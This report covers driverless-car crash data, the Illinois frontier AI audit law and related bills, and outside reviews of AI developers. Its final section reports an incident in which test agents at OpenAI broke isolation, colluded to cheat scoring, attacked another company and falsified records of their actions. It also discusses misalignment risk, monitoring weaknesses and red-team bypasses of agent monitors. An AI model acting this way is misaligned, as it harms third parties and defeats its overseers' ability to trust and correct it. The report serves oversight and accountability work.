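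The most serious gap is that researchers can't calculate crash rates for large operators other than Waymo. Federal rules require crash reports but not mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes full figures for its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. This method doesn't require mileage, but it can't show how often each company's cars crash. Researchers also can't infer a competitor's safety from Waymo's record if the competitor uses different software and sensors.

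Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their monthly miles for every location, with separate figures for supervised and driverless travel. That would be easy, since the companies already have the data, and it seems the most useful single change the US could make. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system could not keep up with a large expansion.

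### Safety cases

A regulator deciding whether to allow a new car can't wait for 14 million miles of results, let alone 275 million. A safety case is meant to inform that decision before such results exist. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

One branch of a safety case might deal with a child running out from behind a parked van. The company would claim that its car avoids the child at least as often as an attentive driver would. It would argue that the car slows beside parked vehicles, detects a small moving figure within a set time and brakes hard enough. The evidence might be track tests with child-sized dummies, thousands of simulated encounters and recordings from supervised driving. A reviewer could challenge a particular step, for instance by pointing out that every test took place in daylight.

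Simulation can also test software on crashes that are too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, but it is only as good as the simulation, and it can't include new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause.

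The draft UN regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, would require a safety case as part of type approval. Companies would also need a safety management system, and officials would assess their test methods. This makes the British regime partly management-based as well as outcome-based. The main risk of a safety case is false assurance, because the company writes the argument and may leave out a hazard it hasn't thought of. Crash data can later expose such mistakes, so Waymo uses its crash figures to check its safety case after deployment. If cars crash more often than the company predicted in its safety case, some part of the argument must be wrong.

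### The school-bus recall

Crash data can miss a dangerous fault if nobody happens to get hurt. In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

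Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

These events added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo, when announcing the recall, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars handle one situation badly. The few seconds a car spends beside a school bus barely affect an average over tens of millions of miles, even though a mistake there could kill a child. Unlike one person's bad habit, a software fault also appears at once in every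 car with the same release. The fleet's good record before 20 August came from different software, so it could not rule out the fault.

The recall also shows the benefits of software, since Waymo repaired the whole fleet in under two weeks without any owner visiting a garage. But the fix came before the recall, so the recall mainly put the defect on the public record.

It also didn't end the problem. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, since it didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

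That can't explain a case on 12 January 2026, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the stop, so the car might not have looked bad compared with average human behaviour.

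The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026. Whatever it concludes, a test of the driving software alone would have missed this error, because the software stopped the car and a person told it to go. To catch such errors, regulators would have to include the remote assistants in the safety case and count illegal passes as failures even when nobody is hurt. Britain's draft principles would allow that, since the first of the ten is to obey traffic law.

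## Illinois: compulsory yearly audits of the largest AI developers

Illinois has chosen a management-based rule, under which the largest AI developers must publish a plan for controlling catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. Regulators can't judge the most capable general-purpose AI models by counting harms, as they can judge driverless cars by counting crashes, because the harms that worry legislators most, such as an attack with an engineered virus, are too rare and too serious.

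Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a plan and have it audited start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). There is therefore no evidence yet of how well the audits work.

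### Which developers and models the Act covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take nearly four months to do that many. Any company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

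Only large frontier developers need an audit. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would be exempt from the audit, however powerful its models.

The count of operations includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit.

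The big advantage of using computing power as a threshold is that a company can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

Illinois law wouldn't treat a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, however capable it was, so its developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on it. If a larger model had already brought the developer under the Act, the developer would still need an audit, but the auditor would have no clear duty to check how the smaller model had been tested. A developer that trained only models below the compute threshold could avoid the Act altogether.

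The gap will widen if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028, when the audits begin. Legislators could respond by covering every model that performs about as well as a company's best, regardless of the computing used to train it. They would then need an agreed test of performance. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers much of the Act, can recommend changes in its yearly reports, but the first isn't due until January 2029.

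### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
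- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

This leaves out most kinds of unreliability. A model that gave fatal doses to a thousand patients, one at a time, wouldn't meet the definition, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident. Made-up answers to factual questions don't violate the Act either. Of the four dimensions of reliability, the Act covers only safety, in the narrow sense of how severe failures are, and only the most severe failures.

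The law's coverage has odd gaps, even among serious harms. If a criminal gang used a model in a cyberattack and directed every step, the attack might not qualify, because people were overseeing the model. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. The state may therefore not hear about a theft until someone has been hurt.

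### The ten matters in a framework

The plan that a large developer must publish is called a frontier AI framework. It has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. setting and applying thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. reducing the risks that its assessments reveal
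4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
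10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The last item matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months.

The Act sets the topics a company must address but lets the company decide what to say about them. Suppose two developers, Northfield and Southfield, worry that their models could help someone make a dangerous virus. Northfield promises that five outside biologists will test every new model for six weeks, and that it will withhold any model that helps a novice complete certain listed steps. Southfield promises that senior staff will compare each model with an internal threshold for biological risk and take "appropriate" action. Both promises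 would probably satisfy the Act, because each describes the developer's approach.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Southfield could therefore keep its framework vague indefinitely, while Northfield would have to publish its reasons if it dropped its biologists.

### The audit, clause by clause

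A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act gives the auditor no deadline for finishing, so the first reports may not appear until well after that.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Accountants have had generally accepted standards for decades, but AI safety auditors have far less to draw on, and Illinois doesn't license them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from an advocacy group, argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet. It proposes that government supply the checks at first and gradually hand them over to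 approved firms.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so the auditor cannot own shares in the developer. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. If Northfield had blacked out the biologists' results in a public report, its auditor could still read them. But the clause mentions "materials" and not staff or working systems, so a developer might argue that it doesn't have to let the auditor question engineers or run new tests on the model.

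The developer may also limit the auditor's note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. There are good reasons for this, since details of how a model helps with weapons would be useful to people trying to build them. But an auditor who can't take notes away will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

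The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. If there were material deviations, it must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. It must also name the people involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

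Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

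The audit clause gives even state officials a right only to the redacted report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines, since $3 million is 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% for breaches of its high-risk rules, or $300 million for the same company.

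### What a clean report would mean

The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish a framework covering the ten matters, follow it, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them. Because Section 10 sets no maximum level of risk, the auditor never has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

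Suppose Northfield's biologists test a new model for five weeks instead of six. The auditor has to consider whether that is a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. Southfield's senior staff hold a one-hour meeting, compare their model with the company's generous threshold and approve it. Southfield gets the cleaner report, despite being less careful, because it did everything it promised.

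The fines make this worse by giving a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises from its framework. Publicity partly counters this, because employees, customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks, which may embarrass Southfield.

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to examine the substance of a developer's safety claims. If Southfield's framework claimed that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, but its own tests showed that they block half, the claim could be materially false, though Southfield could avoid that problem by making a weaker claim.

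### Whether Illinois should have demanded more

Supporters of the Act can argue that a stricter law would have been premature. Legislators need a way to measure safety before they can require a level of it, and Kaur found existing test suites orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare, catastrophic failures. A law that prescribed a particular test might be out of date by the time the audits began. Published frameworks and yearly reports at least create a record of what developers do, and legislators could later use it to write firmer rules. Auditors would also gain experience that few people have now.

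*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed. Those that became law were more modest and mirrored what the industry already did. This makes the Illinois approach easier to pass, but it also suggests that such laws will change the behaviour of careful developers very little.

The main objection is that a weak framework can pass the audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) warns that without outside assurance, the minimum standard of safety rests on "developer-made promises". Illinois requires an outside audit, but the auditor still largely checks the developer against its own promises. The group's paper on federal governance calls for confirmation that the standards are effective as well as followed.

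A clean report would prove little, as the objection says, but that isn't a good argument for having no audit. Without one, nobody outside Northfield could tell whether the biologists had turned up. A sensible amendment would require the auditor to give an opinion, without a pass mark, on whether the company's thresholds and safeguards are adequate for the risks it has identified. Until then, the biggest danger is false assurance, because headlines could present a finding of "substantially complied" as meaning that the model is safe.

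### California and New York

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its Act substantially on California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
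| Thresholds for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because large developers operate nationwide. A company in San Francisco will probably write one framework to satisfy all three states. California law already requires one, so Illinois mainly adds the audit. The published report will be just as useful to readers in California as in Illinois.

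### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace these laws before the first Illinois audit begins. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), six House members, three from each party, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Its leading sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and a yearly audit much like Illinois's. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department,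 to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, welcomes the spending test because it catches laboratories that spend enormous sums but earn little, an improvement on Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. But a developer has to meet both the spending test and the revenue test to be audited, so a laboratory with no revenue would still escape.

The judgement of adequacy is the biggest difference from Illinois. The bill calls a developer's precautions acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $500 billion and sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is

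1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model passes. If the chance were 6%, the expected loss would be $600 billion and the model would fail. But no existing test could reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 6% chance of an event that has never happened. The people who enjoy the benefits may also not be the people who would suffer in the disaster. The standard does force someone outside the company to state a view on whether the precautions are good enough, which nobody has to do in Illinois.

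Verifiers would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, and regulations would determine when corrections are compulsory. But if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Fines for most other violations could reach $1 million a day, so the total for a 100-day breach could far exceed any single fine under the Illinois Act.

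The bill also closes some of the gaps in Illinois's definitions. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and makes any theft of a frontier model's weights reportable, even if nobody gets hurt. But it could widen the gap on computing power. The official reviewing the 10²⁶ limit would have to consider advances in efficiency but could only raise the limit. Such advances are a reason to lower it, because they let capable models stay under it.

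### What Congress would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. A court might have to decide whether a duty that a state has already enacted is "new", though the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue over violations.

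The bill sets no delayed start date for its limits on the states, but it gives developers a year to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, with nothing to replace them until March 2028. Verification of the very largest developers might start even later, because the government must first license someone to do it.

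Obernolte and Trahan had gone further in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on in June. IAPP's *A View from DC* said the draft built on Illinois's audit requirement and would dramatically expand it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI developers, praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower limits on state law and its strong auditing rules.

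Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that senators were working on a different plan. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care could constrain a company like Southfield, whose framework promises too little for the company to violate it, because a court could consider whether its precautions were reasonable as well as whether it kept its promises.

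Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

If the next Congress takes up the idea of requiring audits, it could avoid duplicate audits in Illinois without overriding the state's law. The Illinois Act directs the state to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, including on independent audits, and lets developers comply with those instead. A developer could then have one audit for both governments, and Illinois would keep its own requirement in case the federal one proved weaker or Congress later repealed it.

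## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been able to check

The compulsory audits in Illinois won't start until 2028, but some AI developers already voluntarily let outsiders examine their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has done several of these reviews. In 2026 it reviewed claims by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about the risks its models pose and the speed of its research. It also investigated an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents attacked another company. METR's staff saw far more than the public can, but the companies decided what to show them and could remove confidential details before publication.

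### Is the risk from misaligned models low?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend, a problem known as misalignment. The argument resembles a safety case and has eight main claims. Some concern ability, for instance that the models probably aren't hiding strong capabilities. Others concern inclination, such as the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

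Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

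It is consistent to agree with a conclusion and reject most of the evidence for it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% sure that the risk is low. A report on low-risk models will always look reassuring, but so will 70% of reports on high-risk models, because the company's tests miss the problem. After reading a reassuring report, the reviewer should be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 93%

sure that the risk is low, which is hardly any change. If only 5% of reports on high-risk models looked reassuring, the figure would rise to over 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the quality of a company's tests matters even when a reviewer already accepts the conclusion.

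The internal report that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviews can also lead a company to revise its argument. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for the changes Anthropic was expected to make.

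### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than developers and governments expect. In its November study, METR tried to measure how much AI was already helping Anthropic to build better models. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

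Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, although it saw test results for some of those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR used an index that combines many test results into one score, and estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

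The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR therefore said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. A simple reading of that guess is that, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

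Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than removing evidence without telling readers. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

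The access did let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double, though still substantial. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

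No measurement in this area is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR's wording seems fairer. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

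### What happened at OpenAI?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages and worked together to look for ways to cheat on the test. Some of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

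The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had also closed to its own staff. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

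The original plan was a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample was useful for studying the attack but couldn't show what the other agents were doing. The investigators pointed out the gap, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a much fuller set. METR says this greatly strengthened the report.

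They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Some had also experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and over 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. METR found no sign of large-scale tampering but couldn't rule it out.

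To check how complete the data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced all 100 messages, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the share written by agents whose transcripts were missing.

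METR took no payment for the inquiry but, according to its report, accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The investigators spent the credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. The same model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The reviewers had little choice but to use AI, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of three million tokens is roughly 2.2 million words, which would take a person about 150 hours to read. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person around a century of full-time work.

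But the AI analysts made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. It is therefore less sure of its account than it would be if the incident had been simple enough for people to investigate by hand. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a sensible check, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

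OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the published version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The inquiry therefore explains what the agents did but gives little basis for judging whether it could happen again.

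METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. The NTSB can legally compel companies to provide evidence after a transport accident, and an AI investigator with similar power would have less reason to worry about being invited.

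### Four levels of assurance

The three reviews differ so much in depth that calling them all "independent" isn't very informative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. It defines an audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, using secure access to non-public information.

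| Level | Access | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface; some internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper model access with safeguards removed; safety cases; records of decisions; staff across the company | Months at least | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Long-running concealment; problems in areas not sampled |
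| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

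An auditor at AAL-1 might run a company's model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's tests and check that managers had followed the release procedure. The main difference is that an AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but still assumes nobody is deliberately deceiving them.

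Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that have recently produced a system within three months of the best. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

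They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels possibly several million dollars a year. The credits METR used in six days at OpenAI would have taken up most of an AAL-1 budget before wages, so the estimates may be too low for audits that involve large amounts of data.

### Where METR's reviews fall on the scale

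The October review of misalignment risk falls below AAL-1. The reviewers read a detailed internal document, but they had no access to the models for this review and didn't interview staff. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but they couldn't check whether the company had described its tests accurately.

The November study of research speed falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its length, interviews and access to company-wide data fit AAL-2, but METR mainly analysed results that Anthropic supplied. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of those results and have deeper access to the models.

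The OpenAI inquiry is harder to place because the scale is meant for audits of companies, and this one investigated a single incident. The investigators had unusually deep access to the agents' full recorded reasoning, and access to material on past incidents is part of AAL-2. But the inquiry lasted six days, which is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, and the investigators relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. AAL-1 seems about right, but only for the questions within the agreed scope.

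Several METR employees helped write the paper that proposes the scale, so they almost certainly know about these limits. None of the three reviews could have ruled out deliberate deception by the company.

Short engagements can still give firm answers to narrower questions. For example, one successful bypass proves that a system has a weakness, even if the tester has seen little else. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn, in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

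### What the EU code of practice asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for such models. If developers of the most powerful models sign its safety chapter, they agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

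The code allows a company to release a model without outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it can leave a new model without any outside test.

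The code mainly asks for evaluations of models, while Illinois will require an audit of the company. An evaluator under the code could discover that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, which an Illinois auditor needn't test for. But the evaluator might never learn that managers had ignored an earlier warning. The outside testing the code describes is closest to AAL-1. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including when the company's own information isn't sufficient.

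### Objections to deeper access

Each outside reviewer with access to a developer's confidential information gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported that it had two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near-misses.

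The risk of leaks is more a reason to control how auditors work than to keep them out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored company devices or work on the company's premises, as the investigators at OpenAI did. Different auditors could also examine different parts of the business, so a single leak would reveal less. Technical methods that let auditors run tests without seeing company secrets are promising, but trials with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have so far covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

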